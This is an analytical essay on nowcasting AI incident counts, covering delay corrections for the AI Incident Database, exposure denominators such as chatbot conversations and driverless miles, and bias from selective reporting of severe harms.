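The standard correction changes how much each report counts as evidence about the delay. Write $x_i$ for the date of event $i$, $t_i$ for its reporting delay, and $\tau$ for the date on which the analyst downloads the data. Let $f(t)$ be the probability density of a delay of length $t$, and $F(t)$ the probability that a delay is no longer than $t$. Ignoring truncation would mean choosing the distribution that maximizes the product of the $f(t_i)$. Seaman and colleagues describe maximizing this likelihood instead:

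$$L = \prod_i \frac{f(t_i)}{F(\tau-x_i)}.$$

The denominator is the probability that the report would have arrived by the download date. Dividing by it can change which delay distribution a report favors. Suppose an event happened 12 days ago and its report took 10 days to arrive. Compare two exponential delay distributions, one with a mean of 10 days and one with a mean of 40. The density at 10 days is 0.037 for the first and 0.019 for the second, which favors the shorter mean. The probability of a report arriving within 12 days is 70% under the first and 26% under the second. Dividing the densities by these probabilities gives 0.053 and 0.075, which slightly favors the longer mean. No delay longer than 12 days could have been observed for this event, so a 10-day delay is weak evidence that delays are short.

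If the oldest event in the data is 12 months old, the share of delays longer than 12 months cancels out of this likelihood, so shares of 1% and 50% fit the data equally well. An analyst can still estimate that share by assuming the delays follow a gamma or lognormal distribution, but the assumed shape then determines the estimate.

Seaman and colleagues tried several versions of the correction on 304 people in the UK who had died of COVID-19 by 5 April 2020 and whose dates of first symptoms were known. The observed mean delay from first symptoms to death was 7.1 days, while the corrected means from the gamma distribution ranged from 19 to 36 days. The delay was longer than 30 days for 2% of the sample, but the fitted models put that share anywhere from 21% to 88%. Only 15 of the 304 had fallen ill early enough for a delay of more than 34 days to be visible, so the data provided almost no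 information about the tail of the distribution. Gamma and lognormal curves looked similar over the first month but very different after it.

Part of that range came from an assumption about growth. The mean of 36 days assumed that new illnesses were growing by 14% a day, a figure from early in China's epidemic. Estimating growth from the British data instead gave 11% a day and a mean of 19 days, with a better fit. Knowing the true growth rate would help, because it indicates how many recent events must still be missing. But the growth in AI harms is usually what the analyst is trying to estimate, so assuming it to estimate the delay would be circular.

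Waiting for more data improves a delay estimate more than using a better formula does. From 24 early deaths in China, Verity and colleagues estimated a mean of 18.8 days from symptoms to death, with an interval of 15.7 to 49.7 days. Once China's epidemic had declined, they could also use the total deaths, which narrowed the interval to 16.9 to 19.2 days.

### Filling in a reporting triangle

Nowcasting usually starts from a table that counts events by the month they happened and the month their reports arrived. Analysts call the table a *reporting triangle* because its lower right part is empty, as those months are still to come. The hypothetical one below has data up to the end of March and assumes that no report takes more than two months to arrive.

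| Month of event | Reported the same month | One month later | Two months later | Received so far | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| February | 12 | 8 | | 20 | 25 |
| March | 15 | | | 15 | about 31 |

January is the only complete month. By the end of February, 16 of its 20 reports had arrived, so 80% arrive within one month. January and February together show how those early reports divide. Of the 36 that arrived within a month, 22 came in the same month as the event. The share of all reports that arrive in the same month is therefore

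$$F(0) = \frac{16}{20}\times\frac{22}{36} \approx 0.49.$$

Dividing February's 20 reports by 0.8 gives 25, and dividing March's 15 by 0.49 gives about 31. The raw counts of 20, 20 and 15 suggest a decline, but the estimates grow by about a quarter each month. Seaman and colleagues describe the same calculation as a Kaplan-Meier estimate with time running backwards. The likelihood above also gives this result if the analyst assumes no particular shape for the delays.

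An analyst who ignored truncation would pool all 55 reports. Of these, 37 came in the same month (67%) and 51 within one month (93%). Dividing the recent counts by those shares gives about 22 events in both February and March, and most of the growth disappears. A nowcast that uses uncorrected delays is still better than the raw counts, but it is also too low.

The estimate for March is also very uncertain. Even if the 49% were exactly right, chance would leave a 95% range of roughly 20 to 43 events. The 49% also depends on a single row, in which four January reports took two months. If two reports had taken that long, the March estimate would be 28, and if six had, it would be 34. Seaman and colleagues advise against estimating the longest delays from so few old events. In the British data, they estimated delays only up to 31 days, so that at least 20 people had been ill long enough to show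 a delay of that length.

We can't use the triangle to test the assumption that all reports arrive within two months. If a fifth of them take longer, the true totals are 25, 31 and 38. The growth rate is the same, but every month's total is 25% higher than estimated, including January's, which looked complete.

### The correction for the AI Incident Database

Abraham and colleagues provide the main example so far of this kind of correction for AI incidents. They discard any reporting delay that is negative or longer than five years, typically 8–13% of the records. They use the remaining delays to estimate how many recent incidents are still missing, and increase the monthly counts accordingly. They correct only the last few months, going back as far as the 95th percentile of the observed delays.

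| | Autonomous vehicles | Deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2014 to February 2025 | March 2017 to September 2025 |
| Incidents | 75 | 296 |
| News reports | 565 | 1,114 |
| Median delay | 17 days (from the fitted curve) | 1 day (since 2021) |
| Mean observed delay | 170 days | 17 days (since 2021) |
| Months corrected | 6 | 4 |
| Delays within those months | 82% (from the fitted curve) | 97.7% |

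For vehicles they fit a lognormal distribution, which matched the delays better than an exponential or a Weibull. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the delay follows a normal curve. Here that curve has a mean of 2.84 and a standard deviation of 2.59, with delays in days. The median delay is $e^{2.84}$, or about 17 days, but the spread is enormous. The probability of a delay longer than six months (about 182 days) is

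$$1-\Phi\left(\frac{\ln 182-2.84}{2.59}\right) \approx 0.18,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

According to the curve, about 18% of vehicle incidents should still be missing after six months, when the correction stops. That share falls to 12% after one year and 7% after two. The curve's 95th percentile is 3.3 years, far longer than the six months that Abraham and colleagues give for the observed delays.

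The observed delays are hard to reconcile with a six-month limit, because more than 5% of them are probably longer than that. If half were under 17 days, 95% were under six months and none exceeded five years, the mean could be at most about 182 days. The actual mean is 170 days, so all of these figures could be right only if the delays bunched up just below 17 days, six months and five years, which seems very unlikely.

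The lognormal curve doesn't fit the mean well either. Its mean is about 490 days, because a few extremely long delays dominate the average, or about 110 days if the curve is cut off at five years. The observed mean of 170 days lies between the two, so the curve is at best a rough guide to the slow reports.

Stopping at six months can also create a false trend. Suppose 100 incidents happen every month and the analyst divides by the fitted curve. Any month inside the window shows the correct 100, but a month just outside it shows about 83 because its count isn't corrected. Incidents therefore appear to have jumped by 20% six months ago. Extending the window to two or three years would nearly remove the jump. Rescaling the curve to reach 100% at six months would also remove it, but that assumes no reports arrive after six months.

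In the vehicle data, chance is a bigger problem than this jump. The data average only about 0.6 incidents a month, and 57% of months have none. A month with no reports gets an estimate of zero, whatever share of its incidents has arrived. If half of the latest month's incidents have arrived, there is about a 74% chance of seeing none and a 22% chance of seeing one, which gives an estimate of two. The method is right on average but almost never close in a particular month. With so few incidents, estimating one underlying rate from several months together would be better.

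This matters because Abraham and colleagues classify autonomous-vehicle incidents as in "Rapid Expansion" based on February 2025, the last month in the series, which has four incidents after correction. They assign this phase when the three-month slope is above 0.05. If the correction had raised February's count from two to four, it would have added one incident per month to the slope, many times the threshold.

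The right correction depends on when they downloaded the data. They give the size of the whole database as of 13 October 2025. If the vehicle data came from the same download, February's incidents had about eight months to appear, and the fitted curve implies an increase of only 18%. If they downloaded the data at the end of February, the count should more than double. Anyone publishing a nowcast needs to state the download date as clearly as the reporting delays.

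### Are deepfake reports really so fast?

The recent deepfake data may be less complete than the median delay of one day suggests, because Abraham and colleagues describe no correction for truncation. Truncation matters most for deepfakes, where the monthly averages imply that about nine in ten of the 296 incidents happened in January 2023 or later, and more than a third between February and September 2025. For incidents in those last months, the data can't include delays longer than about eight months.

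Truncation could therefore explain part of the apparent speed-up in deepfake reporting since 2019. The data include 2018 incidents that took four years to surface, but not 2024 incidents that will take as long. The long delays before 2019 also come from a handful of cases, since there were only about 0.2 incidents a month until mid-2020.

The median is probably about right for incidents that become public quickly, because a few missing slow cases would barely change it. The mean is much less reliable. If 10% of deepfake incidents surface only after two years and the rest take 17 days on average, the true mean is 88 days. Incidents from 2022 are now old enough to show long delays, so one check would be to count how many of them took more than a year to surface. For vehicles, truncation is probably a smaller problem because the record covers more than ten years and incidents grew slowly.

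Abraham and colleagues allow the correction to multiply the latest month's deepfake count by up to five, which is hard to reconcile with a median reporting delay of one day. If half of all incidents are public within a day, then nearly half of a month's incidents must have appeared by the end of that month, and the correction should at most roughly double the count. A fivefold correction would mean that only 20% had appeared. Either the correction never reached the limit of five, or it was far too large.

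Their main finding depends little on this correction. They conclude that deepfake risk, after adjusting for media attention and the availability of tools, has stayed above its earlier level since March 2022. The four corrected months make up less than 10% of the 43 months in that period's average, and removing them doesn't change the conclusion. The correction matters much more for judging whether deepfake incidents fell last month.

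### When does the delay end?

Vehicle incidents average 7.5 news reports each and deepfake incidents 3.8, but Abraham and colleagues do not specify whether they measure the delay to the first report of an incident or to every report. They count each incident once in their results but describe one step of the method as adding up reports by month, so either reading is possible.

The difference could be large. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian and a newspaper covers the crash the next day. Six more articles about the investigation, lawsuit and settlement follow over two years. The crash became public within a day, but the average delay across the seven articles might be many months. An analyst who used that average would conclude that most recent crashes were still missing and add incidents that never happened. Follow-up stories might explain why the mean delay for vehicles is as long as 170 days,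 since newspapers usually hear of a serious crash quickly.

The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* page charts reporting lag, which it defines as the time between an incident's date and the publication of its first report. This is the better choice for counting incidents, but it leaves out the time it then takes for someone to submit the article and an editor to accept it. The incident appears in a download only after both steps.

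If this step always took 45 days, a download would contain none of the incidents from the past month and only half of those from the month before, even if newspapers had covered all of them within a day. A nowcast based on publication dates would treat both months as nearly complete. An analyst working from a download therefore needs the delay from the incident to its entry in the database. The delay from incident to publication is right only for someone who collects the articles directly.

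### Completing a partial year

A forecasting project published in January 2026 uses a simpler adjustment. It predicts the number of AIID incidents up to 2030, starting from a full-year estimate for 2025. To get that estimate, it divides the number of incidents so far in 2025 by the share of a year's incidents that had usually happened by the same month in earlier years. If 75% usually happen by the end of September, and the database has 210 by then, the full-year estimate is 280.

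This adjustment accounts for the months still to come, but not for late reports about months that have already passed. Suppose 100 incidents a year eventually reach the database, spread evenly over the months. By the end of September, 75 have happened but only 60 have been entered. The adjustment divides 60 by 0.75 and gives 80, which is a fifth too low, because the 75% comes from earlier years whose late reports have had time to arrive, while this year's count is still missing 15.

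The project's team acknowledges this and lists a proper delay correction as future work. The team switched the adjustment off when it tested the model on 2022 to 2024, so the results provide no evidence about how well the adjustment works. The test also used the current version of the database, which includes 2021 incidents that were reported too late for a forecaster at the end of that year to have seen them.

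The project's headline result is that incidents will be 6 to 11 times as frequent in 2030 as in 2025, but this ratio depends heavily on the starting figure. It compares a forecast of about 1,250 to 2,500 incidents with 215 in 2025. But the project's own table gives 215 for 2024 and a median of 302 for 2025. The same forecast is only about 4 to 8 times 302.

### What dated copies of the database would add

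Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions that AIID counts keep changing, even for past years. These changes are the information that a nowcast needs. The forecasting project's team proposes using weekly copies of the database, which go back to March 2021.

A series of dated copies of the database would produce a reporting triangle directly. If the copy from the end of January has 10 incidents dated January, the next month's copy has 16 and the one after has 20, then the first row is 10, 6 and 4, the number of January incidents each copy adds. The delays run to the date of entry, so they include the time that editors take. The number of follow-up articles doesn't affect the counts, because each incident enters only once.

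The same copies would fix the year-to-date adjustment. An analyst could use them to find what share of a year's final count was usually in the database by the end of September, then divide the current count by that share instead of by the share of incidents that usually happen by then. In the example above, the share in the database is 60%, and 60/0.6 gives the correct 100.

Analysts could also test a nowcast against later counts. They could take the copy from September 2023, fill in the summer of 2023 using only the data available then, and compare the result with the present count for those months. Repeating this for every month since 2022 would show how large the errors usually are and whether a 95% interval contains the later count about 95% of the time. This test would be much more convincing than comparing how well delay curves fit, which is how Abraham and colleagues chose the lognormal.

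The AI Incident Database has a calendar showing who submitted reports on each day, so submission dates are available even without old copies of the database. But a current download cannot show what editors have since changed. If they merge two incidents, or move one from March to January after learning more, an analyst needs an older copy to see what the data looked like at the time. Such changes can make a month's count fall, which the simple triangle doesn't allow for.

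Dated copies don't show when incidents already in the first copy were entered, so those incidents should not count toward the delay estimate. The copies also can't reveal delays longer than the archive, which covers less than six years. When a volunteer works through a backlog, entries may arrive in a batch, as Tesla's late crash reports did. But an analyst who has the entry dates can identify the batch and exclude it when estimating ordinary delays.

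## What counts as one case, and out of how many

A perfect nowcast of the AI Incident Database (AIID) would give the number of entries it will eventually contain, which can differ greatly from the number of harmful events. A measles case is one person with a diagnosis, whereas an AIID entry may describe one death, a safety test that hurt nobody, or thousands of conversations.

### What one entry can stand for

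Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in American users who had sought support for them. They used software built on a language model to check whether each entry matched and to estimate how many harms it described. The software found two matching entries for 2024, each about one suicide. It found 12 for 2025 and estimated that they described between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in total.

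Six of the 12 were about individual people. Three reported safety tests in which chatbots gave testers dangerous answers. The other three were a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a statement by OpenAI on how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. The last two accounted for nearly all of the 2025 total.

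Counting OpenAI's statement as harm was probably a mistake. A user who mentions suicide to a chatbot may get a good answer or a bad one, so the number of such users measures exposure and is part of the denominator. The software seems to have added it to the numerator.

Mengesha and colleagues also searched the OECD's monitor and later estimated the true number of bad conversations from usage data. The apparent trend depends almost entirely on what one counts.

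| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Harms the software found in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000 to 55,000 times |
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| Individual cases in the OECD entries, without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
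| Share of relevant conversations with a bad response | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

The OECD's software groups articles only if they appear within about four days of each other, so a lawsuit or a follow-up story can become a new entry. This is partly why 77 entries contained only three separate cases.

The number of entries can also stay the same while the number of harms changes. The software found six AIID entries for 2022 and six for 2024 about wrongful arrests after a facial-recognition error. It counted six arrests in the 2022 entries and between 15 and 71 in the 2024 entries.

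A severity risk is even more sensitive to the unit. Suppose an analyst treats the six individual cases of 2025 as severe outcomes. This is a broad definition, since some involved only suicidal thoughts. The risk is then 50% if divided by the 12 entries, 0.06% if divided by 10,014 harms, and 0.00015% if divided by 4 million bad conversations. The highest estimate is about 330,000 times the lowest, whereas the delay corrections in the earlier examples changed an estimate by a factor of about three.

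An entry that covers thousands of events also has only one incident date, so the delay-adjusted estimator would treat them all as having happened that day. If that day were last week, the estimator would give them almost no weight, even though many of the conversations took place months earlier.

People don't always agree on what matches either. Mengesha and colleagues had four people label a sample of the chatbot entries and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.68 between pairs of people and 0.81 between the software and each person. The sample is too small to show that the software is better, but the results suggest that much of the difficulty lies in the case definition.

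Safety tests are probably the easiest entries to classify. In October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for children after its testers tried more than 4,000 prompts. The test results are useful evidence of how the product behaves, but they should not be counted as harmful events, because the "teenage" users were testers.

### Fixing the question before counting

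Mengesha and colleagues propose that analysts begin with a *monitoring question* that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which harm to count, and over what period. In their question about chatbots, the denominator is all conversations in a calendar year in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The numerator is the number of these in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

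This makes one conversation the unit for both harm and exposure. An analyst could instead count the teenagers who died by suicide after using a chatbot, but would then need the number of teenage users as the denominator. The choice is like that between the symptomatic CFR and the infection fatality risk. Either is legitimate as long as the numerator and denominator come from the same measure.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

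1. An authoritative source, such as legally required crash reports, gives the number directly.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources. Incident databases can supply a minimum for harm.
3. Experts give a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

The final confidence rating is that of the weaker estimate, so excellent crash data cannot make up for poor mileage data.

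When exposure is rising, the trend is "Escalating" if harm per unit of exposure is also rising and "Mitigating" if it is falling. When exposure is falling, the trend is "Concentrating" if harm per unit of exposure is rising and "Receding" if it is also falling. Total harm can still grow under a "Mitigating" trend if exposure rises faster than harm per unit of exposure falls.

Mengesha and colleagues worked through five questions and labeled three "Unclassifiable": cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests, and investment scams that use deepfakes. For cyberattacks, one annual survey found that breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Abstaining seems right here. A simple count of AIID entries would have suggested that cyberattacks had doubled, from one entry to two.

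### Chatbots and self-harm, step by step

No public source counts the conversations in the chatbot question, so Mengesha and colleagues combined several partial ones.

The estimate of American chatbot users starts with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. About 18% were in the United States. The numbers were then scaled up to include other chatbots, using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI platforms, which fell from about 75% to 60% over the period. The result is 34 million American users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

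They then multiplied by 0.15%, the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Adding up the months gave an exposure of about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. (Strictly, these are user-weeks, since a person with three such conversations in a week counts once.)

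To estimate harm, they used OpenAI's test results for the share of these conversations in which the chatbot responded badly. They took this share to be 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million conversations with bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm grew by a factor of 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell to 1.7/3, or about 0.56, of its earlier level. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as Mitigating, with medium confidence. Their simulation, in which the harm estimates could be off by a factor of two and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5, gave a weight of 58.6% to Mitigating, 31.6% to Unclassifiable and 9.8% to Escalating. These weights include a penalty for uncertainty about the direction of the trend, without which Mitigating would get a little over 80%.

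The user numbers matter much less to this result than one might expect. Write $E_m$ for the relevant conversations in month $m$ and $b_m$ for the share with a bad response. Harm per conversation over a year is then

$$\frac{H}{E} = \frac{\sum_m E_m\,b_m}{\sum_m E_m}.$$

The assumed share of bad responses, $b_m$, was 60% in every month of 2024, so the share for that year is 60% for any number of users. In 2025 the user numbers affect only how much each month counts, and the share would have fallen to 40% even if use had not grown that year. The 0.15% cancels out. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore comes almost entirely from the assumed shares of bad responses.

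Those shares are the weakest part of the estimate, because OpenAI deliberately chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* appears to make the same mistake of treating test error rates as rates for ordinary use. It reports that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time, a figure that probably comes from a 91% score on the hard test cases.

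Other measurements in the same OpenAI report suggest a smaller improvement. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult self-harm conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from the older GPT-4o, while a fall from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction. If the share of bad responses had stayed constant until October 2025 and then fallen by 52%, harm per conversation would have dropped by only about a fifth between the two years. With the same uncertainty factors, the simulation would then give Unclassifiable about 70% of the weight.

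There is stronger evidence that models' responses are improving. OpenAI estimates that undesired responses about self-harm fell by 65% in real use after its 2025 updates. In August 2026 Transluce, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published an independent test of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but still sometimes responded poorly to fiction and role-play about suicide.

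Comparing whole years also hides changes within 2025. On the study's own assumptions, bad conversations peaked at more than 600,000 in July and fell to about 130,000 in December, roughly the level of January 2024, although the annual totals show harm rising by two-thirds. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a reversal within a period.

### Miles

*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) calls the lack of exposure data the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. If reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more failures, or use may have doubled. Each explanation calls for a different policy, and the count alone is not enough to tell which is right. Santoro considers autonomous vehicles the one area largely free of this problem, because regulators can divide crashes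 by miles driven.

Mengesha and colleagues did this for the whole US industry. Companies reported 537 crashes to the road-safety regulator NHTSA for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, most of which damaged only property. With about 57 million miles driven in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, the rate fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to 5.4. Their simulation gave Mitigating a weight of 91%. Abraham and colleagues calculated a much lower rate from AIID entries, 1.67 crashes per million miles, probably because few minor crashes make the news.

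The crash numbers come from mandatory reports, but the mileage for 2025 is partly estimated. Waymo, the largest American operator, announced that it had reached 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, which implies about 170 million by December. To estimate the whole industry's mileage from Waymo's, Mengesha and colleagues averaged Waymo's share of the industry's miles (49%) and its share of crash reports (68%). Using its share of crash reports assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as its competitors, but crashes per mile are what the estimate is meant to measure.

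Using only the 49%, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles. Using only the 68%, it would be about 7.5. Both are below 9.4, so there is still an improvement, but its size is quite uncertain.

### Users and conversations

Chatbot developers know their exposure far better than anyone else does. OpenAI's October 2025 report gives the best public figures.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
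|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people and 0.07% about 560,000. The groups overlap. The figures describe users' condition, which ChatGPT may have had no part in causing, so they are not harm rates, though they can serve as denominators for calculating them.

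An analyst also can't calculate a yearly share from a weekly share alone. The yearly share would still be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, but 7.8% if they were different people every week. To estimate the risk per person, the analyst needs to know which is closer to the truth, and only the company can link one week's users to the next.

Small detection errors can greatly distort the measured rate of a condition this rare. Suppose 0.10% of users are planning suicide, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 0.19% of users, and more than half of those will be false alarms. If a new version wrongly flags 0.2% of everyone else, the published share will rise to 0.29% even though the true rate is still 0.10%. OpenAI cautions that, for reasons like this, its future measurements may not be comparable with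 past ones.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February but did not update the share who mention suicide. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) put weekly users at more than a billion by September. Applying the old share of 0.15% would give 1.5 million people a week, but that share could easily have changed, as the mix of requests has. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice has overtaken writing as the most common kind of request.

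The case study applied the October 2025 share to every month since January 2024. If the true share in 2024 was 0.10%, exposure grew by a factor of 4.5 instead of 3, and harm by 2.5 instead of 1.7. Harm per conversation would still have fallen to 0.56 of its earlier level, because the share cancels out of the ratio.

Counting users also gives five minutes of use the same weight as five hours. Several of the best-known suicides followed thousands of messages, so hours of use, or the number of very long conversations, might be a better measure of exposure. OpenAI's first report on teenage users, as covered by 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), put average use below 15 minutes a day and found that fewer than 2% used ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break. If most of the harm falls on that 2%, a rate per teenage user could understate their risk by a factor of up to 50.

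OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes the aggregated data on individual accounts that the company now publishes. The data help outsiders, but OpenAI still decides what to measure and when to publish. As of May 2026, Google had not released a comparable share for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot, so the case study had to assume that Gemini's users resembled ChatGPT's.

### Clinical decisions

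Santoro considers healthcare the hardest field. Hospitals already track injuries to patients, but most electronic health records do not flag which diagnoses and treatment decisions involved AI. Santoro describes three possible denominators: AI outputs, decisions in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and patient encounters in which an AI system is active.

A hypothetical hospital uses AI in 10,000 patient encounters a year. The AI generates 2 million outputs, mostly in the background, and clinicians respond to 20,000 recommendations. Ten patients are harmed. The harm rate is 5 per million outputs, 5 per 10,000 decisions, or 1 per 1,000 encounters. If an update makes the software recalculate every risk score twice as often, the rate per output halves, though patients are no safer.

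Decisions seem the best denominator for most purposes, because they are where AI can change a patient's care. Hospitals could count them if their records had a field for AI involvement. The number of encounters is easier to estimate from existing records, but counting encounters gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that determined the diagnosis.

Better logging would still not show that AI caused the harm. Some patients are harmed even when their doctors don't use AI, so a rate of 5 per 10,000 AI-assisted decisions could be higher or lower than the rate without it. Finding out requires comparing these patients with similar ones whose doctors did not use AI. Santoro also wants rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an acceptable average can hide a high rate in one group.

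### When a trend is enough

Mengesha and colleagues agree with Santoro that a count of harms needs an exposure estimate beside it. Because good data are scarce, they argue that both numbers can be badly wrong and still give the right trend, provided the numbers are wrong in the same way each year.

Suppose a source captures a share $a_t$ of harms in year $t$, and the exposure measure captures a share $b_t$ of true exposure. If $H_t$ and $E_t$ are the true values, then

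$$\text{measured change in rate} = \frac{H_2/E_2}{H_1/E_1} \times \frac{a_2/a_1}{b_2/b_1}.$$

If $a$ and $b$ stay constant, the last fraction equals one and the measured change is correct. A database that records one harm in a thousand then works as well for this purpose as one that records half of them, except that chance affects its results more.

This argument is sound, and it can guide some policy decisions. If harm is growing mainly because use is growing, limits on deployment or access may help most. If harm per use is growing, the developer needs to fix the product. But the condition often fails, even for the best AI data. For example, NHTSA's rule changes of June 2025 may explain part of the fall from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles.

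If the new rules removed a tenth of the reports that companies would otherwise have filed in 2025, the rate under the old rules would have been about 6.1. The rules could explain the entire decline only if they removed about 42% of the year's reports, and they applied for only about half the year. That seems unlikely, so driverless cars probably did crash less often per mile.

We have no such reassurance for chatbots. ChatGPT's share of chatbot users was falling, its detectors and tests were changing, and interest in chatbot suicides grew after the first lawsuits. Each could change $a$ or $b$ by an unknown amount. A trend also doesn't give the absolute level of harm. Harm per conversation would be classified as Mitigating whether it halved from 60% to 30% or from 0.6% to 0.3%. Estimating a severity risk requires the absolute level, so biases do not cancel out of the estimate even if they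 are stable.

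## Incomplete and selective reporting

For most kinds of harm, incident databases probably overrepresent severe events, because a death is more likely to make the news than a minor injury.

### How missing reports change the severity risk

Suppose $N$ harmful events happen, and a share $p$ of them are severe. Write $q_S$ for the share of severe events that ever reach the database and $q_M$ for the share of milder ones. The database will eventually hold $Npq_S$ severe events and $N(1-p)q_M$ milder ones, so the observed severity risk is

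$$p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{p\,q_S}{p\,q_S+(1-p)\,q_M} = p \times \frac{q_S}{q}.$$

Here $q$ is the reporting completeness for all events, severe and milder combined. A database that captures 1% of severe events and 1% of milder ones gives the correct proportion of severe events on average, but one that captures every severe event and few milder ones overestimates it.

In the example below, 1,000 harmful events happen and 100 of them are severe, so the true severity risk is 10%. The database includes every severe event, and the two columns differ only in how many of the milder events it includes.

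| | A fifth of milder events reported | Two-fifths reported |
|---|---|---|
| Severe events in the database | 100 | 100 |
| Milder events in the database | 180 | 360 |
| All events in the database | 280 | 460 |
| Observed severity risk | 36% | 22% |

If reporting of milder events doubles from one year to the next, the number of recorded events rises by 64% and the observed severity risk falls from 36% to 22%. A reader might conclude that the product fails more often but less dangerously, although nothing about it has changed. The number of severe events stays at 100. If analysts are confident that nearly all severe events get reported, they would do better to publish severe outcomes per unit of exposure, which doesn't depend on the milder events.

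Adjusting for delay doesn't correct for selective reporting. If a share $F$ of the severe outcomes has happened so far, the delay-adjusted estimator divides $Npq_SF$ by $NqF$, so $F$ cancels but the factor $q_S/q$ remains. With half of the outcomes still to come, the naive ratio in the first column is 50/280, or 18%, and the adjusted estimate is 50/140, or 36%. The adjustment moves the estimate further from the true rate, which is 10% in this example, and it probably did the same for Hubei.

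This calculation assumes that the database already includes the events that will turn severe later. Often, though, an event is reported because its outcome was severe. The database might then include only 10 of the 50 events whose severe outcomes are still to come, for a total of 50 + 10 + 180 = 240 events. The estimator would count half of them and put the severity risk at 42%. If only severe outcomes led to reports, the database would hold 50 events, the estimator would count 25, and the estimated risk would be 200%. Before adjusting for delay, an analyst should therefore check whether events usually enter the database before their outcomes are known.

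Severe events can also be less visible than milder ones. A user who gets dangerous advice and survives can complain about it, but if the user dies alone, nobody may ever look at the conversation. If 10% of events are severe, and the database captures 10% of severe events and 20% of milder ones, only 5.3% of the recorded events will be severe.

Analysts who don't know the two shares can still try several plausible values for their ratio. The observed odds of a severe outcome equal the true odds multiplied by $q_S/q_M$. An observed risk of 36% would mean a true risk of 22% if severe events were twice as likely to reach the database, 10% if they were five times as likely, and 2.7% if they were 20 times as likely.

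### Remedies from epidemics

Lipsitch and colleagues call this problem preferential ascertainment of severe cases. People with mild symptoms often don't see a doctor, so they never enter the data. Requiring a laboratory test can reduce this bias if the test also finds mild infections, or increase it if doctors mostly test the very ill. Early estimates of the CFR of swine flu in 2009 ranged from below that of seasonal flu to about 1%, which is roughly half the CFR of the 1918 pandemic. Much of this range came from different judgments about whether missed mild cases or delayed deaths mattered more.

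All the remedies that Lipsitch and colleagues list require a second source of data to show how recorded cases compare with unrecorded ones. Most of these remedies have a plausible AI counterpart.

| Remedy | In an outbreak | Possible AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multipliers | A few clinics look for every case, which shows how many the wider system misses | A few hospitals ask every poisoned patient about chatbot advice | Those hospitals may be unusual |
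| Surveys | Researchers ask a sample of people about symptoms and count deaths in the same population | Researchers ask a sample of users about harm | Most harms are rare |
| Travelers | Officials test everyone arriving from a badly affected area | Researchers study everyone at a school or company that logs all AI use | The group may not resemble other users |
| Severity pyramid | Analysts multiply the risk of hospital admission by the risk of death in hospital | Analysts multiply the risk of needing treatment by the risk of lasting injury among those treated | Each step needs its own data |
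| Blood tests | Antibodies reveal infections that nobody noticed | Random samples of chat logs reveal bad answers that nobody reported | A bad answer may not hurt anyone |
| Follow-up of contacts | Health workers follow healthy contacts of patients, some of whom fall ill | Researchers enroll users before any harm and follow them | The group has to be very large |

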